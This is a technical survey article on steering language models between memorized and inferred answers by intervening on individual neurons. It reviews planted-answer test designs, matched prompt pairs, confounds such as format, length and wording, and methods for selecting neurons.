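# Steering Language Models Toward Memorization or Generalization by Intervening on Individual Neurons

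## What neuron-level steering is and what it acts on

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Some of this text repeats material from the model's training data, and some of it the model works out from the prompt. Neuron-level steering is a group of methods that push a trained model from one of these behaviours toward the other while it runs. The experimenter sets some of the numbers the model computes for each prompt to zero, multiplies them or adds something to them. The model's weights, which are the numbers learned in training, stay the same.

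Fu, Tu and colleagues (2024), in *Think or Remember?*, trained small models on puzzles about named people who each have an animal and a colour. Suppose Vicky is red in every training example about her. A test prompt lists facts about several people, including that Rose is an eagle, Rose is crimson and Vicky is an eagle, and then asks for Vicky's colour. The model should answer crimson if it follows the prompt, because the other eagle is crimson, but red if it follows its training data. Fu and colleagues could switch the model's answer by changing a few of its internal numbers, though for this puzzle they could turn red into crimson far more reliably than crimson into red. A revised version, with Huang as first author, appeared at the EMNLP conference in 2025 as *Neuron-Level Differentiation of Memorization and Generalization in Large Language Models*.

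### Why anyone wants this control

Models sometimes reproduce training passages word for word. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) lists leaks of personal information and copyright violations among the risks. An operator who could reduce recall on prompts likely to cause such leaks could limit them without retraining the model. This would be only a partial remedy, because the passages would stay in the weights and anyone with a copy of the weights could run the model without the intervention.

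Developers compare models on public question sets, but some of those questions and their answers end up in training data, which researchers call contamination. Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, studied Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model whose scores rose after reinforcement learning even when the rewards were random or went to wrong answers. They argue that this training led the model to retrieve answers it had already stored. If so, turning down the neurons involved gives an estimate of how much of a score depends on stored answers. Yan and colleagues recommend the method for this kind of audit, not for improving a model's reasoning.

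People also want more reliable answers, which can require either reasoning or memorization. Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, want to strengthen reasoning because models struggle with problems unlike those in their training data. For medical questions, Fu and colleagues would rather have a model repeat an authoritative source than improvise.

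### The parts of the model

All these models are transformers, which are stacks of similar layers. For each token position the model keeps a running vector, the residual stream, and every layer adds to it. In the notation of Hong and colleagues, the vector for token $x_i$ after layer $l$ is

$$h^{(l)}(x_i) = h^{(l-1)}(x_i) + a^{(l)}(x_i) + m^{(l)}(x_i)$$

where $a$ is the output of the layer's attention block and $m$ the output of its feed-forward block, also called the MLP (multilayer perceptron).

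Each attention block contains several heads, and each head collects information from other tokens and adds the result to the vector at the current position. The feed-forward block processes each position separately. The facts about Rose appear several words before the question, so the information that leads the model to "crimson" must pass through attention at some point.

After the last layer $L$, the model compares the final vector with one fixed vector $u_t$ for each token $t$ in its vocabulary. The resulting scores are the logits, and the model converts them into probabilities for the next token. Leaving aside a final normalization step, and assuming that each colour is a single token, the choice between the two answers comes down to the sign of

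$$h^{(L)} \cdot (u_{\text{crimson}} - u_{\text{red}})$$

Any intervention that turns red into crimson has to move the final vector along this difference, by whatever route.

A linear probe is a classifier that researchers train on a model's internal vectors, for instance to predict from the residual stream whether the answer will be red or crimson. It computes a weighted sum of a vector's entries and converts the sum into a probability. A successful probe shows that the information is present at that point in the model but not that the model uses it, which is one reason to intervene as well as probe.

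An adapter is a small set of extra weights that an experimenter trains on top of a model whose original weights stay fixed. The most common kind, LoRA, adds to each chosen weight matrix the product of two much narrower matrices. It can install a habit such as "Vicky is red" in a large model with little compute. Training an adapter changes how the model computes, so it is part of preparing the experiment, before steering begins.

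The feed-forward block needs a closer look, because many of the neurons in this literature sit there. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, wrote it as a sum. Without the constant bias term, it is

$$\mathrm{FF}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{d_m} m_i\, v_i, \qquad m_i = f(x \cdot k_i)$$

Here $x$ is the vector that enters the block, $k_i$ is a fixed vector of input weights, $f$ is a simple function such as ReLU (which replaces negative numbers with zero), and $v_i$ is a fixed output vector with the same dimension as the residual stream. Each $i$ is one MLP neuron, and $m_i$ is its activation. Qwen models compute the activation as a product, $m_i = \mathrm{SiLU}(x \cdot g_i)\,(x \cdot k_i)$, where SiLU is a smooth function similar to ReLU and $g_i$ is a second vector of input weights. The block's output is still the sum of $m_i v_i$ over all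 neurons.

Setting $m_i$ to zero removes the neuron's contribution, and doubling $m_i$ doubles it, while the direction $v_i$ stays the same. The neuron's direct effect on the choice between "crimson" and "red" is $m_i\, v_i \cdot (u_{\text{crimson}} - u_{\text{red}})$. Changing $m_i$ can also affect this choice indirectly, through later layers.

### Two meanings of "neuron"

Papers in this area use the word "neuron" for two different things. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026), a neuron is a unit of the feed-forward block, the $i$ in the sum above. In *Linguistic Minimal Pairs Elicit Linguistic Similarity in Large Language Models* (2024), Qwen2-7B has 3,584 neurons per layer, which is the width of its residual stream, so a neuron there is one entry of the running vector, better called a hidden-state coordinate. Fu and colleagues intervene on hidden-state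 coordinates, and Yan and colleagues intervene on MLP neurons.

Each layer has about four or five times as many MLP neurons as the residual stream has coordinates. GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 768 coordinates and, by the default in Hugging Face's *Source code for transformers.configuration_gpt2*, 3,072 MLP neurons per layer. Published figures for Qwen2.5-Math-7B conflict. Yan and colleagues give 14,336 neurons per layer, four times the residual stream's 3,584 coordinates. The configuration file, Hugging Face's *Qwen2.5-Math-7B / config.json*, gives 18,944, and *Reviser* (2026) lists the same number for the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B, so 18,944 is the figure to use.

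| Study | Model | Width of residual stream | MLP neurons per layer | What the study changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues | GPT-2 (addition) | 768 | 3,072 | about 1,000 coordinates across all layers |
| Fu and colleagues | GPT-2-medium (Vicky) | 1,024 | 4,096 | about 2,560 coordinates across all layers |
| Yan and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 3,584 | 18,944 | 10 MLP neurons in a layer |

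Fu and colleagues set their method to shift the 10% of all coordinates that correlate best with the behaviour, which is more than "a few internal numbers" suggests.

The difference between the two meanings matters most for claims about individual neurons. An MLP neuron is a distinct part of the computation because the function $f$ acts on each activation separately. A coordinate of the residual stream is not. Every attention head and MLP neuron in earlier layers can add to it, and every one in later layers can read from it. One could rotate the whole residual stream, adjust all the weights that read from it or write to it to match, and get the same outputs (normalization steps aside) from a model whose coordinates hold different values. This doesn't work for MLP neurons, because rotating the activations before applying $f$ generally gives a different result from rotating them afterward.

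Changing many coordinates at once is therefore closer to adding a vector than to switching components on and off. If $S$ is the set of selected coordinates, $d_j$ the shift for coordinate $j$, $\alpha$ a strength setting and $e_j$ the vector with a one in position $j$ and zeros elsewhere, the intervention at a layer is

$$\Delta h = \alpha \sum_{j \in S} d_j\, e_j$$

This is a single direction with its entries outside $S$ set to zero, a trimmed version of what other papers call a steering vector.

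MLP neurons are easier to single out, but one neuron may not correspond to one behaviour. In the 16-layer model that Geva and colleagues examined, a typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 neurons in a layer. In at least about 68% of cases, the top token for the layer's combined output differed from the top token of every individual neuron in the layer.

### What counts as memorization and generalization

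Memorization here means answering by reproducing something stored from training. Generalization means producing a correct answer that was not in the training data, by using the input or a learned rule. The rule also comes from training. For example, a model that answers "crimson" must have learned from its puzzles that animals of one kind share a colour. The distinction is whether the answer itself was stored. Individual studies use narrower definitions, which do not all cover the same cases.

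Research on privacy and copyright mostly concerns verbatim recall, meaning word-for-word reproduction of training text. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini et al., 2022) gives a standard definition. A string is extractable with $k$ tokens of context if it follows some $k$-token passage in the training data, and the model produces it when given that passage and always picking the most probable next token. For example, if the training data contain "My phone number is" followed by someone's number, and the model completes those four words with that number, the number is extractable.

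A model can sometimes reproduce text it hasn't memorized, because some text is easy to guess. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares training passages with similar passages that the model never saw. On Wikipedia text, OLMo 2 32B completed the last ten tokens of unseen passages about 24% as often as those of training passages. That share can't be attributed to memory, so steering a model away from "recalling" short strings may partly damage its ability to predict ordinary prose.

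Verbatim recall also misses much of what models store. In *FictionalQA* (2025), which used a purpose-built dataset, models often learned facts without being able to reproduce any document that contained them. "Vicky is red" is a stored fact of this kind. Fu and colleagues therefore define memorization as replicating seen training examples, and they design their tests so that the stored answer is wrong for the prompt. The output alone is then enough to tell which behaviour occurred. In their other task, adding four numbers, the stored answer is a random string that training attached to certain pairs of numbers.

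Real memorized answers are often right, so on a contaminated benchmark a memorized answer looks identical to one the model worked out, and the experimenter has to infer which it is from other evidence. Yan and colleagues treat a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. This evidence is indirect, because training could also improve the model's reasoning or formatting. As a control, they use LiveMathBench, a benchmark of newer questions.

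Hong and colleagues define memorization differently, as poor generalization, in which a model solves a familiar problem but fails when someone systematically alters it. Detecting this requires comparing the model's answers to a problem and its variants. To find the internal signal, however, they sort questions rather than answers. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, score each question in one large test set by how much reasoning it demands, and they assigned whole datasets of arithmetic or factual questions to either the reasoning-intensive or the memory-intensive group. A question about the capital of the USA counts as memory-intensive however the model answers it. A signal that separates these groups may track the type of question, which is a weaker finding than a switch between two ways of answering the same question.

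The most direct definition of memorization is counterfactual. It compares the predictions of a model trained with an example to those of a model trained without it. Carlini and colleagues decided against this definition because it can require hundreds or thousands of training runs, which is impractical for large models.

### Where the method comes from

Geva and colleagues proposed that the feed-forward block works as a memory. They sampled 160 neurons and asked graduate students to study the 25 training passages that activated each one most strongly. The students found at least one recurring pattern for every neuron. One responded to text ending in "substitutes", another to text about television shows. On this view, $k_i$ is a key that detects a pattern and $v_i$ is a value that favours certain next words. The evidence for the values was weaker. In the upper layers, the word that $v_i$ favoured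 matched the actual next word of the neuron's top passage up to 3.5% of the time, compared with 0.0004% expected by chance. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), among others, still uses the key-value reading.

If the block is a memory, it should be possible to interfere with a particular item in it. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, tried this on BERT, an earlier transformer that fills in blanks. For a fact such as the capital of Ireland, they looked for the MLP neurons that contributed most to the right answer across several phrasings, and found about four per fact. Setting these neurons' activations to zero cut the probability of the correct answer by 29% on average, and doubling them raised it by 31%. Neurons chosen only for being highly active made almost no difference (a 1.5% fall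 when zeroed). So a few neurons can matter a good deal to a fact, although most of the probability remained after they were zeroed. The experiment strengthened or weakened recall, but it did not give the model a competing answer to work out.

The idea of redirecting a behaviour at run time came from work on truthfulness. *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel et al., 2023) trained a probe on each attention head to tell true answers from false ones. The best head's probe was 83.3% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing. The method then selected the heads with the most accurate probes and, at every generated token, shifted their outputs in the "truthful" direction by a fixed number of standard deviations. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, this raised the truthfulness of the model Alpaca from 32.5% to 65.1%, though strong shifts made the model less helpful.

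Fu and colleagues take the run-time shift from this work, apply it to hidden-state coordinates instead of attention heads, and use it to steer the model between giving a stored answer and inferring one. Yan and colleagues' method is closer to that of Dai and colleagues. They scale the activations of selected MLP neurons up or down and observe the effect on answers that the model probably saw in training.

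## Building a test that separates the two behaviours

To tell memorization from generalization, an experimenter needs prompts on which the two behaviours give different answers, one that the model can only have stored in training and one that it can only have worked out. Many existing tests don't meet this condition. The evaluation guide *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) lists memorization among the ways a model can solve many reasoning benchmarks without reasoning.

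*The Riddle Riddle* (2026) pairs each genuine riddle with a twin that reads like a riddle but has a plain, literal answer. The more of a riddle a model had memorized, the higher its odds of answering the original correctly (odds ratio 1.43) and the lower its odds on the twin (0.76). Only the twin separates memorization from generalization, because the memorized answer is wrong there.

With riddles, experimenters have to estimate what a model has memorized. In *Neuron-Level Differentiation of Memorization and Generalization in Large Language Models*, Huang, Fu and colleagues (2025) plant the stored answers during training. Their definition of memorization also requires the stored answer to be wrong, which in 2024 was only a feature of the tests.

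### Two tasks with planted answers

The puzzle about Vicky's colour, which Huang and colleagues call in-context inference, adapts an induction task from bAbI, a collection of toy reasoning problems. A program randomly picks a target name, role and colour from 26 names, 40 roles (the animals) and 24 colours, then adds other people to make a short story. In training, the story implies the colour that the model has seen with Vicky's name, so recall and inference give the same answer. In the test, the story implies a different colour.

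In the other task the model adds four numbers between 1 and 999. Huang and colleagues chose ten pairs of numbers, such as 91 and 497, and gave each pair its own random code. When a training problem ends with one of these pairs, the target output is the code instead of the sum. The test uses the same pairs with new numbers in front. For 21+285+91+497, the inferred answer is 894 and the memorized answer is the code for 91 and 497. The ordinary training problems exclude the ten pairs, so the model never sees a correct sum for them and can infer one only by applying what it learned from other numbers.

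The planted problems make up 1% of the training examples for GPT-2, or about one problem in every three batches of 32. Each pair therefore appears about once in a thousand examples. For the larger model, Meta's LLaMA 3.2-3B with a trained adapter, the share is 7%.

The test prompts in the addition task are new because their first two numbers are new. A model that answers with the code has learned to associate a certain pair with a certain code and applies this to the new problem, rather than repeating a whole training example. This is closer to responding to a trigger than to the verbatim recall that raises privacy and copyright concerns.

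Huang and colleagues tried a third task, in which LLaMA decodes thirteen-letter ciphertexts and ten three-letter endings require codes. It has the same structure, strengths and weaknesses as the addition task.

### Stopping while the model does both

Both behaviours have to occur in one model, on one kind of prompt. Huang and colleagues generated training examples without limit and stopped training when the test outputs showed a mixture of the two. For the colour task, they stopped GPT-2-medium when 28% of answers were memorized, 55% were inferred and 17% were neither. The smaller GPT-2 struggled with this task. For addition, they stopped GPT-2 at 62% memorized and 38% inferred. They trained LLaMA for a fixed number of passes and kept the version with the best balance.

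Such a mixture may exist only for a limited stretch of training. Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, trained a small transformer on sums of two four-digit numbers and gave 5% of the training problems a wrong answer. By step 4,000 the model gave the true sum for nearly all the mislabelled problems, although it had never seen those correct answers. After step 5,000 it began to switch to the wrong answers, and it eventually reproduced them almost perfectly. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, found instead that two-layer networks learned wrong labels slightly faster than correct ones at the start of training. So Huang and colleagues probably stopped their model, at 62% and 38%, partway through a shift, and stopping a few thousand steps earlier or later might identify different neurons.

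The figures for the colour task are also harder to interpret than they look, because Huang and colleagues say in the main text that each name has one fixed colour, but in the appendix that each name occurs with five. If the appendix is right, and any of the five counts as a memorized answer, a model guessing at random among the 23 colours other than the inferred one would pick a memorized colour about 22% of the time. At the stopping point, 45% of the answers were not the inferred colour, and 28% counted as memorized. If the model recalled some of that 45% and guessed the rest at random, lucky guesses would make up about 5 of the 28 percentage points, so most of the memorized answers would still be real recall.

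Five colours per name is probably the right figure, because it explains why the model learned to use the story. The name alone would then give the right colour only about one time in five, whereas with one colour per name the model could have answered every training question by memorizing each name's colour.

The addition task doesn't have this problem, since no model produces a particular random code by luck.

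### Matched pairs

The next step is to compare the model's internal activations during the two behaviours. Simply comparing all the prompts that led to memorized answers with all those that led to inferred ones would mix differences in behaviour with differences between the prompts. Huang and colleagues avoid most of this with what they call pairwise extraction:

1. Run a test prompt and note whether the answer is the memorized or the inferred one.
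2. Rearrange the prompt without changing its meaning. In the colour task, shuffle the statements before the question. In the addition task, swap the first two numbers, so that 21+285+91+497 becomes 285+21+91+497.
3. Run the rearranged prompt.
4. If one version gave the memorized answer and the other the inferred one, save the hidden states from the end of both prompts. Otherwise discard both.

Most prompts fail the last step. Fu and colleagues reported in 2024 that rearranging changed the behaviour for only about 11% of colour prompts and 8.5% of addition prompts. New test prompts are very easy to generate, so the researchers could still collect as many pairs as they wanted. At those rates, 80,000 pairs would take roughly 730,000 colour prompts or 940,000 addition prompts.

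| Task | Model | Examples with a planted answer | Memorized / inferred outputs when training stopped | Prompts that changed behaviour | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | GPT-2-medium | all | 28% / 55% | about 11% | 80,000 |
| Addition | GPT-2 | 1% | 62% / 38% | about 8.5% | 80,000 |
| Colours | LLaMA 3.2-3B with adapter | all | best balance within 30 epochs | not reported | 13,000 |
| Addition | LLaMA 3.2-3B with adapter | 7% | best balance within 50 epochs | not reported | 6,500 |
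| Cipher | LLaMA 3.2-3B with adapter | 7% | best balance within 30 epochs | not reported | 2,400 |

The great advantage of these pairs is that both members contain the same words and differ only in their order. The order may still matter, though. *Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2024) reports that models reason noticeably worse when premises come in an unhelpful order, even though the order makes no logical difference. If "Rose is crimson" near the end of the story makes the inference easier, for example, stories with that order will produce the inferred answer more often, and some of the selected neurons may respond to the order. Huang and colleagues could check this by training a classifier to predict the behaviour from the order of the statements alone.

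The filter also selects a particular kind of prompt. Define the margin of a prompt $x$ as

$$m(x) = \log P(\text{crimson} \mid x) - \log P(\text{red} \mid x)$$

The model prefers the inferred answer when the margin $m$ is positive and the memorized one when it is negative. Rearranging the prompt changes the margin by some $\delta$, and the preference flips only if $\delta$ has the opposite sign to $m$ and is larger in size. Shuffling harmless statements usually shouldn't change the margin much, so the prompts that pass the filter should mostly be those where the model was nearly undecided.

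Other work on small changes to prompts supports this. Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, removed accents and apostrophes from French questions or added typing errors. In all six models, most of the answers that went from right to wrong were to the quarter of questions where the two most probable answers had been closest together.

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *When Irrelevant Text Matters*, found the same for models that answer yes-or-no questions about images. When they added an irrelevant passage to each prompt, the new margin was close to a linear function of the old one, $m_c \approx a\,m_0 + b$. For LLaVA-1.5-7B on one benchmark, $a$ was 0.55 and $b$ was −1.05, which puts the new tipping point at $m_0 = -b/a \approx 1.9$. With the passage added, the model tended to keep answering "yes" only if "yes" had started out nearly seven times as probable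 as "no".

Borderline prompts are a reasonable place to look for what determines the model's choice. But the roughly 90% of prompts that didn't change may differ in kind, for example because the model recalls Vicky's colour so strongly that no shuffle changes its answer. An intervention that works on borderline prompts may have much less effect on these, so flip rates are hard to interpret without knowing the prompts' margins.

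Another way to get pairs is to tell the model which behaviour to use. Minder, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, gave models a false statement such as "Paris is in England", asked where Paris is, and added an instruction either to rely on the statement or to ignore it. The right answer is England under the first instruction and France under the second. They counted a question as solved only if the model answered correctly under both, and after fine-tuning, models solved 85–95% of questions. Most questions therefore give a pair, and the experimenter doesn't have to wait for the model to switch between behaviours on its own. However, the activations also differ because the instructions are worded differently, a problem that Huang and colleagues' pairs don't have.

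### Output format

In the addition task, the two behaviours also produce different kinds of text. GPT-2 learned to add only when its training answers spelled out intermediate steps, so an inferred answer begins with a calculation and a memorized one with a code. Huang and colleagues record the hidden states at the end of the prompt, just before the model writes its first token, when it must already be preparing one kind of text or the other. A neuron whose activation differs between the two behaviours could therefore help start a calculation but have no role in choosing between memory and inference.

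The activations provide some evidence of this. In the addition task, Fu and colleagues found the largest differences between the two behaviours in the last layer. In the colour task, where both answers are colour words, the last layer showed no clear difference. They attribute this to the output format. The colour task is therefore the better guide here, and it shows differences in the middle and later layers before the last one.

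Du and colleagues avoid the problem by their choice of wrong sums. For 3012+2473, the true answer is 5485 and the planted one is 7143. The two differ in every digit, so the model can't get any part of the planted answer by adding correctly. Inside the model, the two behaviours overlapped. Reading an answer directly off the residual stream at layer 2 of 4 gave the true sum for about half of the mislabelled problems and the planted one for about 10%. At layer 3 it gave the planted answer almost every time. The model was apparently still doing the addition and then overriding the result.

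Liu and Lu also used answers of the same kind for both behaviours. Their networks learned addition modulo 113 (add two numbers and keep the remainder after dividing by 113) from data in which up to 80% of the labels were wrong. Liu and Lu could recover the correct rule almost perfectly by keeping only the strongest frequency in each neuron's weights. Dividing the neurons into a memorizing group and a generalizing group worked less well, because the rule was spread over many neurons. The networks are tiny, so the result may not carry over to language models. Still, it raises the possibility that the behaviours look more separable in the four-number task than they are, because the difference in output format accounts for some of the separation.

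### Memory against inference, or memory against the prompt

In the colour task, the stored answer contradicts the story. Researchers call such cases knowledge conflicts. A typical prompt states that the capital of Poland is London and then asks for the capital of Poland. Vicky's puzzle is harder because the model has to infer the colour rather than copy it. But in both cases, a neuron that changes the answer might control how much the model relies on the prompt over its training, rather than whether it recalls or reasons. An addition prompt doesn't contradict the model's training in this way. One of its two answers comes from a calculation and the other from a trigger. There may therefore be no reason to expect neurons that steer one task to steer the other.

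Research on knowledge conflicts also shows that the balance can depend heavily on wording. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, ran knowledge-conflict prompts on 31 models. In Qwen3-14B, just rewording a plain question as a sentence beginning "Of course" changed the share of memorized answers by 95 percentage points. A test with a single wording, like each of Huang and colleagues' tasks, can't show whether the neurons it finds would work with another wording.

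Fouilhé and colleagues also found that a low rate of memorized answers can mean that the model never stored the fact. Small models hardly ever gave the true author of a book when the prompt named a false one. But GPT-2 and the smaller Pythia models got none of the authors right even without the false statement, so they had no stored answer for the prompt to override.

### What goes wrong when the two sides are different tasks

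Comparing questions that call for reasoning with questions that call for recall can be misleading, though it would be much easier than planting. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) first compares MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, with PopQA, a set of short factual questions. The mathematics problems are longer, so a classifier that knew only the length of each prompt could tell the two sets apart with 0.965 accuracy. A probe on a model's activations could therefore do well just by detecting length.

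Nabi then paired questions of nearly equal length, but this left only 20 examples. So he added two more datasets, GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and TriviaQA (trivia questions), and sampled so that the two sides had similar distributions of length. This produced 200 questions on each side. He tested several classifiers on them, with the activations coming from the small model Qwen3-0.6B:

| What the classifier uses | Accuracy |
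|---|---|
| Prompt length | 0.6475 |
| Word frequencies in the prompt | 0.960 |
| The model's activations | 0.9975 |
| The model's activations, with labels shuffled | 0.4875 |

Matching the lengths removed most of the length signal, though not all of it. The word-frequency classifier, which knows nothing about the model, still got 384 of the 400 questions right. The probe got 399. So at most 15 questions separate "the activations reveal reasoning" from "the prompts contain different words". The shuffled labels don't help with this. They show that the probe can't find a pattern where none exists, but here a pattern does exist, namely the vocabulary of mathematics. Nabi accepts this and claims only that one direction separates these groups of tasks. (He also found that the direction moves during reinforcement learning.)

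Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, found something similar with three types of reasoning, each from its own benchmark. A probe on Qwen3-14B's activations identified the type with 100% accuracy. They then removed from the activations everything a linear model could predict from the benchmark's identity, the number of answer options and the response length. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

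The model may still have a signal for the type of reasoning. Each type came from exactly one benchmark, so removing the benchmark's identity would have removed any linear trace of the type too, even a real one. The experiment shows that one dataset per category isn't enough to find such a signal. The same doubt applies to Hong and colleagues' reasoning direction, which also rests on sorting whole datasets.

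Huang and colleagues' pairs do much better by this standard. Length and word frequencies are the same within each pair, so a classifier using only these would do no better than chance.

### Design rules

- Plant the stored answer and make it look like the inferred one. In the addition task, 91 and 497 could call for a fixed wrong number instead of a code, with the same intermediate steps (or none) before either answer. The experimenter would have to drop any prompt whose true sum happens to equal that number.
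- Check separately that the model has stored the planted answer and that it can do the inference. For Vicky, this means a story with no clue to her colour, and then a story about a name with no colour attached.
- Use the same words and the same length on both sides, and train a classifier on whatever still differs, including the order. If it beats chance, it offers a rival explanation for the neurons.
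- Record the margin of every prompt. Test the intervention on prompts that didn't change when rearranged as well as on those that did.
- Write each task in several wordings and keep some of them out of the search for neurons.
- Decide before the experiment which outputs count as memorized, and estimate how many of them a guessing model would produce.
- If the two sides have to come from existing datasets, take both sides from each dataset. Otherwise the label is just the name of the dataset.

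## Selecting the neurons

The matched pairs provide two sets of activations, one from runs that ended in a memorized answer and one from runs that ended in an inferred answer. The experimenter then chooses which neurons to change, from about 25,600 hidden-state coordinates in GPT-2-medium or about 530,000 MLP neurons in Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Some selection methods rank neurons by how well their activations predict the behaviour and others by how much the output depends on them, and the two rankings can be very different.

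### Mean difference and correlation

Fu and colleagues start from the neuron-wise mean difference, or NMD. For each hidden-state coordinate $j$, they take its activation in the generalizing member of a pair, subtract its activation in the memorizing member, and average over all $N$ pairs:

$$\mathrm{NMD}_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(h_j^{\text{gen},\,n} - h_j^{\text{mem},\,n}\right)$$

An NMD near zero means that the coordinate has the same average value in both behaviours. (Fu and colleagues write of neuron "weights" here, but they mean activations.)

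They use the NMD to set the size of the shift that they later apply, but they choose the coordinates by a different number, the Pearson correlation between a coordinate's activation and the behaviour. To compute it, give each run a label $y$, 1 if the model generalized and 0 if it memorized. Half of the runs have each label, so the standard deviation of $y$ is 1/2. The covariance of activation and label is

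$$\mathrm{Cov}(h_j, y) = \tfrac{1}{2}\mu_{\text{gen}} - \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{\mu_{\text{gen}}+\mu_{\text{mem}}}{2} = \frac{\mathrm{NMD}_j}{4}$$

where the two $\mu$ are the coordinate's averages in the two behaviours. Dividing by both standard deviations gives the correlation:

$$\rho_j = \frac{\mathrm{NMD}_j/4}{\sigma_j \cdot 1/2} = \frac{\mathrm{NMD}_j}{2\sigma_j}$$

Here $\sigma_j$ is the coordinate's standard deviation over all the runs together, so it includes the gap between the two averages. If $s_j$ is the spread within each behaviour (taken as equal for both), then $\sigma_j^2 = s_j^2 + \mathrm{NMD}_j^2/4$. The correlation is then $d_j/\sqrt{d_j^2+4}$, where $d_j = \mathrm{NMD}_j / s_j$ is the standardized difference. This always rises with $d_j$, so ranking coordinates by the size of their correlation is the same as ranking them by the size of their standardized difference.

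Suppose neuron A has an NMD of 0.8 and a within-behaviour spread of 0.3. Its total standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.09+0.16} = 0.5$, so its correlation is 0.80. Neuron B has an NMD of 2.0 and a spread of 4.0, which gives a total standard deviation of about 4.12 and a correlation of about 0.24. A ranks first even though B has the larger NMD, which makes sense if the aim is prediction. If the distributions are bell-shaped, guessing the behaviour from A's activation alone would be correct about 91% of the time, compared with 60% for B.

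Neither the NMD nor the correlation uses the pairing. Swapping partners between pairs would leave the NMD unchanged, because the average of the differences equals the difference of the averages, and the correlation pools all the runs. This may underrate B. If B's activation depends mostly on which name appears in the question, both members of a pair share most of that variation, and B could be about 2.0 higher in the generalizing run of nearly every pair. Dividing the NMD by the standard deviation of the within-pair differences would reveal such a consistent difference.

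Fu and colleagues ran a grid search, trying a range of settings and keeping the best, and chose the top 10% of coordinates in both of their GPT-2 tasks. A significance test would not have given them a natural cutoff. The 80,000 pairs give 160,000 activations per coordinate, so even a correlation of 0.01 would be about four standard errors from zero.

The NMD is close to zero in the first layers and grows with depth. The design makes the low early values almost inevitable. Both members of a pair end in the same token, so their vectors at that position begin nearly identical and can differ only after attention brings in information from earlier tokens. The growth is harder to interpret, because the NMD also increases if activations in general get larger from layer to layer.

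### One classifier per layer

Classifier accuracy is a better way to compare layers because it doesn't depend on the scale of the activations. Fu and colleagues trained a classifier for each layer to predict the behaviour from the hidden state at the end of the prompt. Each classifier is a neural network with two hidden layers, both twice as wide as the residual stream. Accuracy on held-out pairs was higher in later layers and with more training data. So one can often predict the behaviour before the model starts to answer.

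The classifier doesn't identify individual neurons because it takes the whole layer as input. For GPT-2-medium, it has about 6.3 million weights, enough to exploit complex combinations of coordinates that the language model may never use.

Yan and colleagues trained a linear probe on each layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B to separate leaked questions from stable ones, which the model answered correctly both before and after reinforcement learning. The probes did best at layer 20 of 28 and worse in later layers. The difference from Fu and colleagues' rising curve for GPT-2 probably has more to do with the set-ups than with the models. GPT-2's last layers are preparing the first token of one answer or the other, so the two cases should be easy to tell apart there. Yan and colleagues' two groups consist of different questions, and the leaked ones were by definition too hard for the original model, so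 their probes may partly detect difficulty.

A linear classifier can also select neurons if its training penalizes using many of them. Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) examined this method on false answers in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*. They asked the model Gemma 3 4B each question ten times and kept only the questions it got right every time or never. They then trained a logistic regression with an L1 penalty on the activity of 348,160 MLP neurons. The penalty is proportional to the sum of the absolute weights and pushes most of them to exactly zero. The method selects the neurons that keep a non-zero weight.

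The classifiers worked well on two of the three question sets. On biomedical questions, the classifier ranked a random false answer as more suspicious than a random true one 97% of the time. But the selected neurons were far from unique:

| Question set | Neurons selected | Selected neurons with a close substitute | Overlap between repeated selections | Share also chosen with an L2 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
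| TriviaQA (trivia) | 10 | 7 | 0.47 | 10% |
| BioASQ (biomedicine) | 8 | 8 | 0.69 | 25% |
| NQ-Open (web questions) | 4 | 4 | 0.45 | 0% |

A close substitute here is an unselected neuron whose activation has an absolute correlation above 0.7 with that of a selected neuron. Cavus and colleagues measured overlap by repeating the selection on randomly redrawn training data. They divided the number of neurons that two selections share by the number that appear in at least one, so an overlap of 0.47 means that roughly six in ten neurons from one selection reappear in the other.

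The L1 penalty explains much of this. If two neurons carry the same signal, the penalty $|w_1|+|w_2|$ is the same whether one neuron gets all the weight or both share it, so small quirks of the data can determine which one is selected. An L2 penalty, $w_1^2+w_2^2$, is lowest when the two share the weight equally, so it produces a different ranking. By contrast, Fu and colleagues' correlation ranking scores each coordinate separately, so it keeps all the duplicates, and its top 10% may contain the same information many times.

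### Why a correlated neuron may not matter

A neuron's activation can correlate with the behaviour without contributing to it. Suppose an MLP neuron in layer 10 is active only when the model is about to answer "crimson". It adds a multiple of its output vector to the residual stream, and that vector usually has a non-zero entry in each of the 1,024 coordinates. All 1,024 coordinates then correlate with the behaviour to some degree, including any that later layers use only in ways that don't affect the colour.

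The correlation can even have the opposite sign from the neuron's effect. For example, a late-layer neuron might reduce the model's confidence by lowering the logit of "crimson" whenever "crimson" is well ahead. It would be most active in the generalizing runs and so have a positive NMD, but raising its activation would make "crimson" less likely.

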